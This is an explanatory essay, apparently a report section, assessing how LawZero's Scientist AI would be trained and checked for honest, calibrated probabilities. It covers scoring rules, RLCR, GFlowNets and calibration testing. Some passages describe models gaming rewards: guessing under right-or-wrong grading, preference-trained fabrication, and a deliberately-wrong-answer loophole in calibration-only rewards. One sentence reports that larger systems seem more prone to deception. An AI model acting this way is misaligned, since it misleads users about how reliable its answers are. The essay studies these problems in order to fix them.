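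The main argument is that what people say usually depends on how things are. Suppose a thousand papers, product sheets and forum posts in a dozen languages report that a compound dissolves in water. A model that includes the compound's solubility can account for all of them with that one fact and a rule that chemists mostly report what they find, while a model without it has to account for each report separately. The first model is shorter, so it has a higher probability under a prior that favours short descriptions. It also makes the reports more likely.

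Facts also constrain one another in a way that communication acts do not. For example, "Anna said that it dissolves" and "Ben said that it doesn't" can both be true, even though "it dissolves" and "it doesn't" can't both be. Evidence about one fact therefore changes the probabilities of many others, so a model can't adjust each fact separately to suit each record.

However, a shared mistake can explain many records too. People repeat the story about the Great Wall because they heard it from others, so its popularity explains most of what they write. That popularity is itself a fact about the world, so factual latents could dominate even if the truth of the story played no part. This would be harmless here, because optics would settle whether the story is true. A false theory with its own textbooks and case reports is harder to deal with, because its parts support one another.

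Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how small language models deal with consistent and inconsistent errors. He trained them on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability the correct solution received, compared with all the wrong solutions that his error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59% when the errors were random. When the errors followed one false rule for each type of problem, it scored 49%, showing no preference for correct solutions.

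In larger models, with 418 million to about 3 billion parameters, Krestnikov varied how the training data picked each wrong answer. When the models could learn the pattern behind the wrong answers, the correct share fell from about 55% to 43%. With one consistent false rule, however, the correct solution still scored about 56%, and he has no measured explanation for this exception. He also designed two experiments to show that models prefer the truth because it compresses the data better, but both turned out to measure something else.

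Krestnikov's models had no source labels, measurements or variable for the truth of a claim, so his results do not refute LawZero's assumption. But they count against relying on compression alone to expose a consistent falsehood. The data probably also need to contain evidence that contradicts the falsehood, such as a measurement.

### Making the words mean what they should

Even if factual latents dominate, they may not mean what their wording suggests. Medical textbooks once attributed most stomach ulcers to stress, until researchers in the 1980s traced most of them to a bacterium. In a trained network, the variable for "Stress causes most stomach ulcers" might track whether textbooks say so rather than whether it is true. Textbooks are usually right, so for most medical claims the two would give the same answer.

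Bengio and colleagues expect the data to prevent this, through what they call semantic anchoring. A factual latent has to fit many kinds of evidence at once, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, and other statements that follow from it or contradict it. The system also uses the same words for the latent as for the content of people's claims, so the simplest solution is to learn one shared meaning for both. A divergent meaning would require a longer description, which would be justified only if it improved predictions enough. In the ulcer case, a variable that tracked textbooks would predict the old textbooks very well, but not the biopsies that showed bacteria or the patients whom antibiotics cured.

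The argument is much weaker when there is no evidence like a biopsy. For example, almost all the evidence about whether a minister knew of a leak may be testimony. A variable meaning "well-informed people say she knew" could fit that evidence about as well as one meaning "she knew".

Bengio and colleagues consider a version of this objection. Outside mathematics and formal science, most training data are communication acts, so the factual syntax might not carry over to subjects where it is rare in the Predictor's training. They reply that the Explainer must propose "x is true" as a latent variable whenever a source asserts x, so the Predictor is trained on factual statements in every domain where people make claims. The dataset would also contain scientific measurements, and they expect the distinction between facts and claims to extend more easily to new subjects because language builds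 sentences from reusable parts.

This practice doesn't correct the system, because nobody shows it whether the minister knew. Training favours a variable that helps to explain the testimony, and a variable with the wrong meaning might do that too. Bengio and colleagues describe their claims here as premises that need empirical validation, and say that the Predictor should express uncertainty or the system should abstain where the anchoring is weak. But a variable with the wrong meaning could still have a confident probability, so people would need another way to discover that the anchoring had failed.

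### Deciding what counts as verified

The designers of the pipeline also have to decide which statements count as facts and which as claims, and LawZero's examples are inconsistent on this. Bengio and colleagues say that scientific theories should enter as communication acts, so that the system can weigh competing theories without having to accept the current consensus. Yet LawZero treats both "The Earth orbits the Sun" and "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as facts. Both are true, but they are conclusions from a great deal of evidence, unlike a thermometer reading. When designers give some scientific statements factual status, as the paper allows, their judgement becomes part of the data.

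Recording a claim as a fact can do lasting damage, because P_n assigns a probability of 1 to every recorded observation. If the pipeline records the invented results of a fraudulent drug trial as measurements, no later evidence can lower their probability, and the posterior shifts towards causal models in which the drug works. Recording a real measurement as somebody's claim usually does less harm, since the system only treats good evidence as weaker than it is. This is a good reason for the paper's rule that records default to communication acts. A pipeline could be even more cautious and record "the thermometer read 13°C" instead of "the temperature was 13°C", in case the thermometer was broken.

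Bengio and colleagues expect rare labelling errors and propose to handle them with data-quality checks and more abstention. The checks could help, but abstention is less promising because a Predictor that matched P_n perfectly would give the false record a probability of 1, and nothing in its answer would indicate a need to abstain.

Moral claims raise a different difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether "torture is wrong" has a definite truth value. Bengio and colleagues argue that the pipeline doesn't have to take a side, since everyone can accept that the statement "Agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false, whatever they think about morality. They claim accuracy only for statements with definite truth values and do not promise that the system will converge on moral truth.

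This keeps the dataset neutral, but the same question arises when the pipeline labels whether the speaker was making a claim. If it labels "torture is wrong" as a claim, the Explainer has to include the claim's truth as a latent variable, and the Predictor has to give that variable a probability. If it labels the sentence as a preference, there is no such variable. Users can avoid the problem by asking whether most people in a country think torture is wrong, which is an ordinary factual question, but not if they want to know whether torture is wrong.

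### Testing the idea

There is still no finished algorithm for contextualization. Billions of documents are too many to sort by hand. An existing language model is an obvious candidate, but its misreadings would then enter the data as records.

For the finished Predictor, Bengio and colleagues suggest tests with closely matched statements. The examples below are mostly invented:

| Test | Statements to compare | Answers to look for |
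| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual and attributed wording | "The Earth is accelerating upward" and "The Flat Earth Society stated that the Earth is accelerating upward" | Near 0 and near 1 |
| Paraphrase | "The compound dissolves in water" and "The compound is water-soluble" | The same |
| Translation | One statement in English and in French | The same |
| Contradiction | "The compound dissolves in water" and "The compound does not dissolve in water" | Adding up to 1 |
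| Entailment | "It dissolves in water and in alcohol" and "It dissolves in water" | The first no higher than the second |

They would also run such comparisons on subjects that the training data cover mostly through people's claims, and inspect samples of the Explainer's statements.

These tests could catch many failures, but a variable that tracked what reputable sources assert might pass most of them. It would assign the Flat Earth claim a probability near 0 and could give the same answer in French. A better test would use questions on which reputable sources were once wrong. Researchers could train a Predictor on medical records from before doctors changed their view on ulcers, including the early biopsies, and see whether its probabilities began to differ from what the textbooks claimed.

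No published experiment appears to have trained a system on data contextualized in this way yet. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core components of the Scientist AI at scale. The closest existing work trains language models on documents labelled with metadata such as their web domain. *The SMeL Test* describes the resulting models as small proofs of concept. The labels identify a document's source, but they do not separate facts from claims or provide a variable for whether a claim is true.

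Other evidence suggests that labels alone may not be enough. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers further trained language models on documents that presented false information as fact. When they added clear signs that the documents were false, the training could still increase the models' belief in the information, and the signs weakened that belief only for the most egregious claims. The models could easily identify the documents as false when asked directly. Training no longer implanted the belief effectively when the researchers told the models to pretend that the information was true.

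Unlike these models, LawZero's Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model, and its training would require it to estimate whether a claim is true separately from whether somebody made it. A small first experiment could test the second difference on its own. Researchers could rewrite the same false documents as communication acts, train a language model to give separate probabilities for "the source said this" and "this is true", and check whether the probability of "this is true" still rises.

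## Training the system to report honest probabilities

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 70% for some statement. Training will teach a system to answer "70%" only if that answer scores better than any other. If the scoring favours overconfident answers, the system will learn to give them, however carefully LawZero prepares the data.

A scoring rule takes a reported probability q and an outcome a, which is 1 if the statement turned out to be true and 0 if it was false, and returns a number. Here the number is a loss, so lower is better. The rule is proper if honesty is the best policy: when the true probability is p, reporting q = p gives the lowest expected loss. (This assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome.) The two best-known proper rules are

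Brier loss = (a − q)²

Logarithmic loss = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q).

The logarithmic loss is just −ln q for a true statement and −ln(1 − q) for a false one.

Take a forecaster whose true belief is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she has a 70% chance of a Brier loss of 0.09 and a 30% chance of a loss of 0.49, so her expected loss is 0.21. If she reports 1, she loses nothing 70% of the time and a full point 30% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.30. The table adds two more reports and a third rule, the plain distance between the report and the outcome:

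| Report, when the true belief is 0.7 | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss | Expected distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | Infinite | 0.30 |

The distance rule isn't proper. When the probability of an event is above 50%, the expected loss is lowest for a report of 1, so a system trained on this rule would learn to round every such probability up to certainty.

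If the system's belief is p and its report is q, the expected Brier loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty itself, and no report can reduce it. The second term is the squared gap between the report and the belief, so only an honest report minimizes the expected loss.

The choice between the two proper rules matters for an oracle that people consult about rare disasters. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the system reports 0.1%. The Brier loss penalises this error of 0.9 percentage points as much as it penalises reporting 50% when the truth is 50.9%. The logarithmic loss penalises the tenfold underestimate almost 90 times as heavily as the error near 50%. Under both rules, reporting the true probability minimises the expected loss, but training never reaches that minimum exactly, and the Brier loss does very little to correct errors in small probabilities.

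### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models use neither rule and instead give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If a system gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, answering "yes" earns 0.7 points on average, "no" earns 0.3 and "I don't know" earns none. The best policy is therefore always to answer "yes", and this would be true even at a probability of 0.51.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of grading is why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. They asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, while an admission of ignorance has none. More generally, they prove that abstaining is never the best response under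 right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this grading and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

Preference training can also encourage overconfidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models trained on human ratings reproduce the raters' preference for confident, fluent answers, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an honest admission of doubt.

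Kalai and colleagues propose to fix the grading by taking points away for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. Someone with confidence p who answers can expect

p − (1 − p)k

points. To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold t, this has to equal zero when p = t, which gives

k = t / (1 − t).

A 50% threshold therefore needs a penalty of 1 point, and a 90% threshold needs 9. (For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.) Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm depends on the question and the user, so Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each test's instructions. They want the rule added to existing benchmarks, because if it appeared only in new hallucination tests, developers would still tune their models to the old benchmarks.

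Their argument about incentives shows only that a model which maximises test scores would guess. For an oracle, a fixed threshold also has the same weakness as True, False and Unknown verdicts, because with a threshold of 75%, a system that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure would both answer without reporting how sure they are.

### What happens to calibration during training

The first stage of training a language model already uses a proper scoring rule. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and its loss is the logarithmic loss on the word that follows. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why models tend to be calibrated at this stage. Suppose the responses a model rates most likely have a total probability of 80% under the model but make up only 70% of the training text. Scaling down their probabilities slightly would lower the loss. A model whose loss is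 at a minimum therefore can't have this kind of error, as long as it is flexible enough to make this correction.

Two early results fit this account. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked language models whether proposed answers were true, and took the probability of the word "true" as the model's confidence. Large models were fairly well calibrated when the questions came in a suitable format. In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and much less closely afterward.

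This is still calibration about text, as in the Great Wall example. For exam questions, it is nearly the same as calibration about the truth, because most published answers are correct.

Kalai and colleagues show that a model calibrated about text must make some mistakes when it generates facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%. The model has to give a date, and it picks plausible ones in proportion to their probability. A Predictor doesn't face this problem, because it never has to pick a date. If someone asks whether a stranger was born on 3 July, it can answer 0.3%.

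Later training usually makes models overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which reinforcement learning made well-calibrated models overconfident, and one in which longer reasoning made overconfidence worse. Models may still retain information about their uncertainty, though. A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, also cited in the paper, found that after preference training, the confidence models stated in words was better calibrated than their internal probabilities. Moore's finding that newer models are still overconfident on average suggests that the problem has not gone away with scale.

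### Rewarding a calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. Their method, RLCR, trains a model to give an answer together with a confidence q, and pays it

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right, and −q² if it is wrong.

The RLCR reward is the usual point for a correct answer minus the Brier loss on the stated confidence. It is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose the model takes their exam once for every threshold t between 0 and 1, and answers whenever its stated confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 − t points and a wrong one loses t points, so answering breaks even on average when the chance of being right is t. The average score over all the thresholds is exactly half the RLCR reward. To maximize its expected score at every threshold, the model has to state its actual confidence.

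One might worry that a model would sacrifice accuracy to make its confidence easier to get right. Some earlier methods rewarded calibration alone, and they left exactly this loophole: a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% gets a perfect Brier score. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward closes it. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p honestly, the expected reward is

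p − p(1 − p) = p²,

so a likelier answer always earns more. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

Replacing the Brier loss with the logarithmic one would reopen the loophole. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 minus an expected loss of 0.69, or −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% would score 0. A deliberately wrong answer would outscore any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The proof works for any bounded proper rule, given enough weight on correctness, but the logarithmic loss is unbounded. Its unbounded penalties are also what make it good at keeping the model honest about small risks. The problem arises only when the model chooses the statement as well as its probability, so it does not affect a Predictor that receives its statements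 from somebody else.

For their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two different paragraphs. The researchers supplied eight paragraphs with each question and left out neither, one or both of the relevant ones, each in a third of cases, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They compared RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correct answers, and with ordinary training plus a second model that learns to predict when the first is right. They then tried the trained models on six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. The calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

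| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Rewarded for correctness and calibration (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

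In the second row, the calibration error equals the error rate on HotpotQA and on the other tests, as it would if the model reported full confidence in every answer. Its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. This supports the argument about incentives, since rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no incentive to report lower confidence.

RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. But a model that reported 62% confidence in every answer, roughly its accuracy, would also be calibrated. Its average Brier loss would be about 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the RLCR model. The lower loss shows that the RLCR model had learned something about which of its answers were doubtful, though much of the improvement came from no longer reporting certainty.

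Most of the gain came from the reward, not from telling the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the RLCR model from doing this analysis, its error rose only to 0.09.

The advantage was smaller in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematical tests, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, but the second model for confidence also reached 0.10. A variant that first learned from 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis did slightly better, at 0.08, but its accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%.

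An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. For example, answers with a stated confidence of 80% could be right 59% of the time. The RLCR model's confidences on these questions were also inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers of which at most one could be right, the confidences often added up to more than 100%. An oracle would have to do much better, since people would want to use it mainly on questions nobody has answered yet.

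RLCR also needs the correct answer to each training question to score the model's stated confidence. Those answers are not available for questions such as whether a minister knew about a leak, or for most of the latent variables in LawZero's design.

### Making the posterior the target

The Scientist AI is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, P_n, instead of known correct answers. P_n has a definite value even for statements whose truth nobody will ever learn. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective, J, that is zero when the Predictor, Q, matches P_n on every question and positive otherwise. J must not depend on what happens when people use the answers. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that developers could optimise J with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks.

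For a small problem, a proper scoring rule is enough to build such an objective. The forecaster in the earlier example thought that it rains in Montreal on either 10% or 40% of New Year's Days. To train a network on her problem, a computer can toss a fair coin to pick one of the two climates, simulate six New Year's Days, show the network the first five and score its forecast for the sixth with the Brier loss. Over many simulations, the network gets the lowest average loss by reporting the posterior probability of rain. After one wet day and four dry ones, its best answer is 23%, the same as the forecaster's, and nobody has to calculate that figure to train it.

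This works because the simulator draws its climates from the prior. To do the same for the Scientist AI, LawZero would need a simulator that draws whole worlds from the prior, including everything the people in them write. Nobody can build that, so the real objective has to lead the system to the posterior in some other way.

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that having only one minimum is safer because more computing power then brings a Scientist AI closer to the one right solution, while current systems seem to become more prone to deception as they grow. Without a unique minimum, two very different Predictors could score equally well, and training could end up with either of them, even though one might be dangerous.

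Even if an objective has a unique minimum, training may never get close to it. A small average loss can also hide serious errors. If the objective averaged the squared gap between Q and P_n over a million questions, a Predictor could score 0.0001 while being completely wrong on a hundred of them, and those might be the questions about how to stop a pandemic. Bengio and colleagues partly address this by requiring that training give significant weight to questions about harm.

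### Approximating a sum that nobody can compute

For the forecaster's two climates, the denominator in Bayes' rule is the sum of two products, each the prior probability of a climate times the probability of her records under that climate. For the Scientist AI, the sum is over causal models. There are 29,281 possible causal diagrams without loops for five variables, and more than 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten. The design has a variable for every statement, so no computer will ever finish the sum.

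Approximate methods avoid the sum by sampling. The product for a single explanation is usually easy to calculate, even when adding up all the products is infeasible. If a network could generate explanations with frequencies proportional to their products, a modest number of samples would approximate the posterior well.

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to do this. Researchers at Mila, including Bengio, introduced the method in 2021. The network builds an explanation z piece by piece, for instance word by word. Write F(z) for the probability that it generates z and R(z) for the product of the prior and the likelihood. In one version, training minimises

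(ln C + ln F(z) − ln R(z))²,

where C is a single number that the network learns along the way. The loss is zero for every explanation only if C × F(z) = R(z) throughout, so each explanation's frequency is proportional to its product.

Suppose there are only two explanations, with products of 0.06 and 0.02. The loss reaches zero when C is 0.08 and the network generates the first explanation 75% of the time and the second 25%, which are their posterior probabilities. If it generated each half the time, no value of C could fit both. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same products as rewards would train the network to always generate the first explanation.

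In practice, the network learns mostly from explanations that it generates itself. Suppose it never generates a third explanation, whose product is 0.04. The network could have zero loss on the other two and still report 75% and 25%, when the correct figures are 50% and 17%, with 33% for the missing explanation. The loss would not reveal this mistake, which is bad for a safety tool because the missing explanation might be the one in which the plan goes wrong.

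In 2022, Tristan Deleu and colleagues used GFlowNets to approximate a posterior over causal diagrams, and Bengio and colleagues cite this work as an early implementation. A year later, Edward Hu and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models*. They treated the chain of reasoning between a question and its answer as a latent variable and fine-tuned existing models to generate chains in proportion to their posterior probability.

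This shows that the method can handle explanations written in ordinary language. However, the products came from a language model's probabilities for text, so the posterior described how likely people would be to write a piece of reasoning, not whether it was correct. LawZero would need to use the same technique with a Predictor that separates the two. The 2026 paper mentions Hu's work as a precedent for the Explainer but doesn't commit to using GFlowNets.

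### A quick estimate and a slower one

The Predictor can return a probability after a single pass through the network. Alternatively, the Explainer can first suggest latent statements that bear on the question, and the system then averages over whether they are true. Bengio and colleagues compare the first method to fast, intuitive thinking and the second to slow, deliberate thinking.

Suppose a doctor asks for the probability that an antibiotic will clear a patient's infection within a week. The quick estimate is 85%, because most such infections clear up. The Explainer then proposes two latent statements: "The bacterium is resistant to this antibiotic" and "The patient will take every dose". The Predictor gives them probabilities of 20% and 90%, and for simplicity they are independent. It also estimates the chance of recovery in each of the four cases:

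| Resistant? | Every dose? | Probability of the case | Chance of recovery | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Yes | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.648 |
| No | No | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Yes | No | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The contributions add up to 0.726, so the slower answer is about 73%.

A perfect Predictor's two answers would agree, whichever statements the Explainer chose, because the probabilities in the table would imply the direct estimate. Using smaller questions helps only if they are easier for the network than the large one. That seems plausible here, since a network might have learned a lot about rates of resistance and still fail to use it when answering directly.

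The gap between 85% and 73% is useful because it shows that the Predictor's probabilities are inconsistent, and Bengio and colleagues describe training as driven by removing such inconsistencies. The Explainer also works during training. When it proposes a latent statement to explain a record, the probability the Predictor gives the record depends on the probability it gives the latent statement. Training on the record therefore adjusts both, even though nobody observes whether the latent statement is true.

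Thirty latent statements would produce more than a billion cases, far too many for a table. The system would instead draw truth values at random according to the Predictor's probabilities and average the results. In the antibiotic example, the average of 100 draws would usually be within about six percentage points of 73%, and the average of 10,000 draws within about half a point.

Taking more draws does not correct errors in the probabilities being averaged. If the Predictor put the chance of resistance at 5% when the posterior was 20%, the slower answer would settle at about 83%, and a million draws would only make it look more precise. Damani and colleagues found something similar in a simpler setting, where averaging their model's stated confidence over several analyses of the same answer improved calibration only modestly, because the analyses already mostly agreed. Bengio and colleagues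 likewise say that the Explainer saves computation and is not an independent source of truth.

### What the training plan lacks

LawZero has not published a concrete objective that meets its requirement. The 2026 paper lists the properties J should have, and the methods above achieve some of them in small problems, but nobody has shown how to combine them into one objective for an open-ended set of natural-language statements. Latent statements are the hardest part. A proper scoring rule can determine the probability of something that people eventually observe, but the probability of a hidden fact depends on all the related evidence and on the prior.

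Bengio and colleagues want the prior to be neutral, but the one they suggest favours short descriptions, and a description's length depends on the language it is written in. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits starts out about 1,000 times less likely. "The drug is safe" is shorter than "the drug is safe except for people who lack a certain enzyme", so this prior favours the first until the data contain enough harmed patients to outweigh the prior. With plenty of data the difference becomes negligible, but data on rare hazards are scarce by definition. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could engineer the prior to steer the system's answers, but they leave that risk outside their analysis.

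There is also no evidence at scale. The 2026 paper's claims about accuracy hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. The closest thing to a practical test of training for honest probabilities, RLCR, used one small model, an answer key and a loss that LawZero may not be able to use for latent statements.

RLCR also started from a pretrained language model, as did Hu's experiments. LawZero has ruled this out for the final Predictor, which will therefore have to learn from scratch everything such a model already knows about language and the world. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the approach can reuse today's network designs, training methods and raw text, and the 2026 paper claims that the same computing budget should be enough in principle to match a language model's predictions. Neither claim includes the computing needed for the Explainer or for rewriting the data. In the antibiotic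 example, 100 draws with three probabilities each would take 300 evaluations of the Predictor, compared with one for the quick estimate, and LawZero would have to compute many such averages during training as well as when people ask questions.

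## Checking whether the probabilities are calibrated

However LawZero trains its Predictor, somebody will have to compare the probabilities with what actually happens. The check needs hundreds or thousands of answers, and it works like this:

1. Collect statements that somebody will be able to settle, each with a rule for settling it. An example in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) asks, on 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. The Office for National Statistics settles it with a release on 13 August.
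2. Record the system's probability for each statement before it has any access to the answer.
3. When the answers are in, group the statements by stated probability.
4. In each group, compare the stated probability with the share of statements that turned out true.

Here are the results for an invented oracle that answered 1,000 questions:

| Stated probability | Questions | Turned out true | Share true | Gap |
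| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 200 | 160 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 100 | 0.2 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group. Only the first group has a gap, and it contains a fifth of the questions, so the error is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

Bad luck is not a plausible explanation for that gap. If each of the 200 statements had really had a 90% chance, about 180 would have come true, give or take four or so. With only 20 statements, of which 16 came true, the share would be the same 80%, but a perfectly calibrated oracle would do that badly about 13% of the time. (Both calculations assume that the questions are independent. Fifty questions about one election are closer to a single question.)

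### Why calibration is not enough

The Brier score for the same 1,000 answers is their average Brier loss. Each true statement in the first group adds 0.01 to the total and each false one adds 0.81. Continuing through the other groups and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.186. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split this number into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

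Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probabilities and frequencies, here 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.002. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the overall frequency, which is 44%:

0.2 × (0.8 − 0.44)² + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.44)² + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.44)² = 0.062.

The uncertainty term depends only on the questions and equals 0.44 × 0.56 = 0.246. The score is therefore 0.002 − 0.062 + 0.246 = 0.186.

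An oracle that answered 0.44 to all 1,000 questions would be perfectly calibrated but useless, like the system that forecast a 25% chance of rain every morning. Its calibration error and resolution would both be 0, so it would score 0.246, considerably worse than the first oracle.

An oracle can also have a good Brier score and be poorly calibrated. For example, an oracle might say 0.99 on half its questions, of which 93% turn out true, and 0.01 on the other half, of which 7% turn out true. Its Brier score is about 0.07, far better than 0.186. But events to which it gives a 1% chance happen 7% of the time, which would badly mislead a doctor weighing a small risk of a terrible outcome. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* reports a calibration error alongside an accuracy score for this reason.

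Brier scores from different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because a low score may just mean that the questions were easy. If only 5% of the events in a test happen, an oracle that always answers 5% scores 0.048 without using any information about the individual questions.

### Good averages and bad groups

Suppose an oracle gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a side effect, and 100 of them go on to suffer it. The predicted risk matches the overall rate but not the rate in each age group. Of the 800 patients under 65, 40 (5%) had the side effect, compared with 60 (30%) of the 200 older patients. The oracle gave the younger group twice the true figure and the older group a third of it.

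In 2018, Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group in a large collection that the testers specify. The groups can overlap, so the collection could include older patients, patients with kidney disease, and older patients with kidney disease. To achieve multicalibration, an algorithm repeatedly searches for a group in which some stated probability is off by more than a chosen tolerance and changes those predictions to the observed frequency. If older patients are a fifth of all patients, correcting their predictions from 10% to 30% lowers the overall Brier score by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. As long as the groups aren't tiny, every correction lowers the score by at least some minimum amount, and the score can't go below zero, so the algorithm eventually stops.

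Multicalibration covers only the groups on the list, and a long list needs a lot of data. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics define more than a million combinations, most with too few patients to measure calibration. If testers examine thousands of groups, some will look badly calibrated by chance.

Evaluators should check an oracle's calibration separately by at least subject, language, how far ahead the question looks, and whether it concerns a serious harm. Questions about harm might be 1% of a test. An oracle that was off by 30 percentage points on all of them, and perfectly calibrated on the rest, would have an overall calibration error of only 0.003.

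### Bins, new questions and leaked answers

The table above is simple because the oracle gave only three probabilities. A real system outputs values such as 0.87, 0.883 and 0.91, so the tester has to put nearby values in the same bin, and the result depends on how wide the bins are.

Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose an oracle gives 100 statements a probability of 0.9 and another 100 a probability of 0.7, and 80 in each group turn out true. With separate bins, the calibration error is 0.1. With one bin for everything above 0.6, the measured error is zero, because the average stated probability and the share of true statements are both 0.8. Narrow bins can show errors that aren't real, because each bin holds fewer questions. A perfectly calibrated oracle that says 70% on ten questions will show an average gap of about 0.11 from chance alone, compared with about 0.01 on 1,000 questions. A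 calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without the number of questions and the bins used, and a comparison between two systems should use the same bins for both.

Good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tests models on biological hypotheses and finds that calibration does transfer between domains. But the dataset was built so that half the hypotheses in every domain were true, and the paper acknowledges that this may explain the transfer. If a piece of evidence is four times as likely when a hypothesis is true as when it is false, and half of all hypotheses are true, the right answer is 80%. In a field where only one hypothesis in ten is true, the right answer given the same evidence is about 31%. A system that had learned to answer 80% given this evidence would look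 calibrated in every balanced domain but be overconfident in that field.

Leaked answers can also make a system look better calibrated than it is. Researchers often test models on past events because waiting for new ones is slow, but a model's training data may already include the outcomes. Suppose an oracle assigns 90% to each of 200 statements. It has memorized news reports about 100 of them, all of which are true, and 80 of the other 100 are true. Overall, 90% of the statements are true, so the oracle looks well calibrated, but on new questions only 80% of the statements it rates at 90% would be true.

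Telling the model to ignore what it knows does not solve this, because prompted "forgetting" does not reproduce real ignorance, according to earlier work cited in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026). That paper splits its results by whether events fell before or after each model's training cutoff. Leaks can also be subtle. If a question asks whether a minister will resign by December, and the test material shows that the question closed in March, the model can infer that she probably resigned. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) guards against this by giving the model only the closing date that the market originally posted. The safest approach is to ask about events that haven't happened yet, as the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) does in its FutureEval benchmark.

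### Rare events

An oracle's most important answers may be very small probabilities, and these are the hardest to check. Suppose it says that a procedure has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident, and 3,000 trials pass without one. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no accident would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

The chance of seeing no accident in 3,000 trials falls to 5% when the real accident rate is about one in a thousand. So the trials give good reason to think the rate is below roughly that level, but this limit is still a thousand times higher than the oracle's figure of one in a million. If the real rate were one in 10,000, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no accident. In general, n trials without an accident support an upper limit of about 3/n, so checking a claim of one in a million takes about three million trials.

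Testers can learn more by pooling different statements. If an oracle gives a 0.1% probability to each of 3,000 unrelated statements, about three should come true. If thirty do, the oracle is understating these probabilities by a factor of ten. This test measures the oracle's calibration across the whole set, but it can't show that a particular answer, such as one about an engineered virus, is reliable, because the 3,000 statements may be nothing like it.

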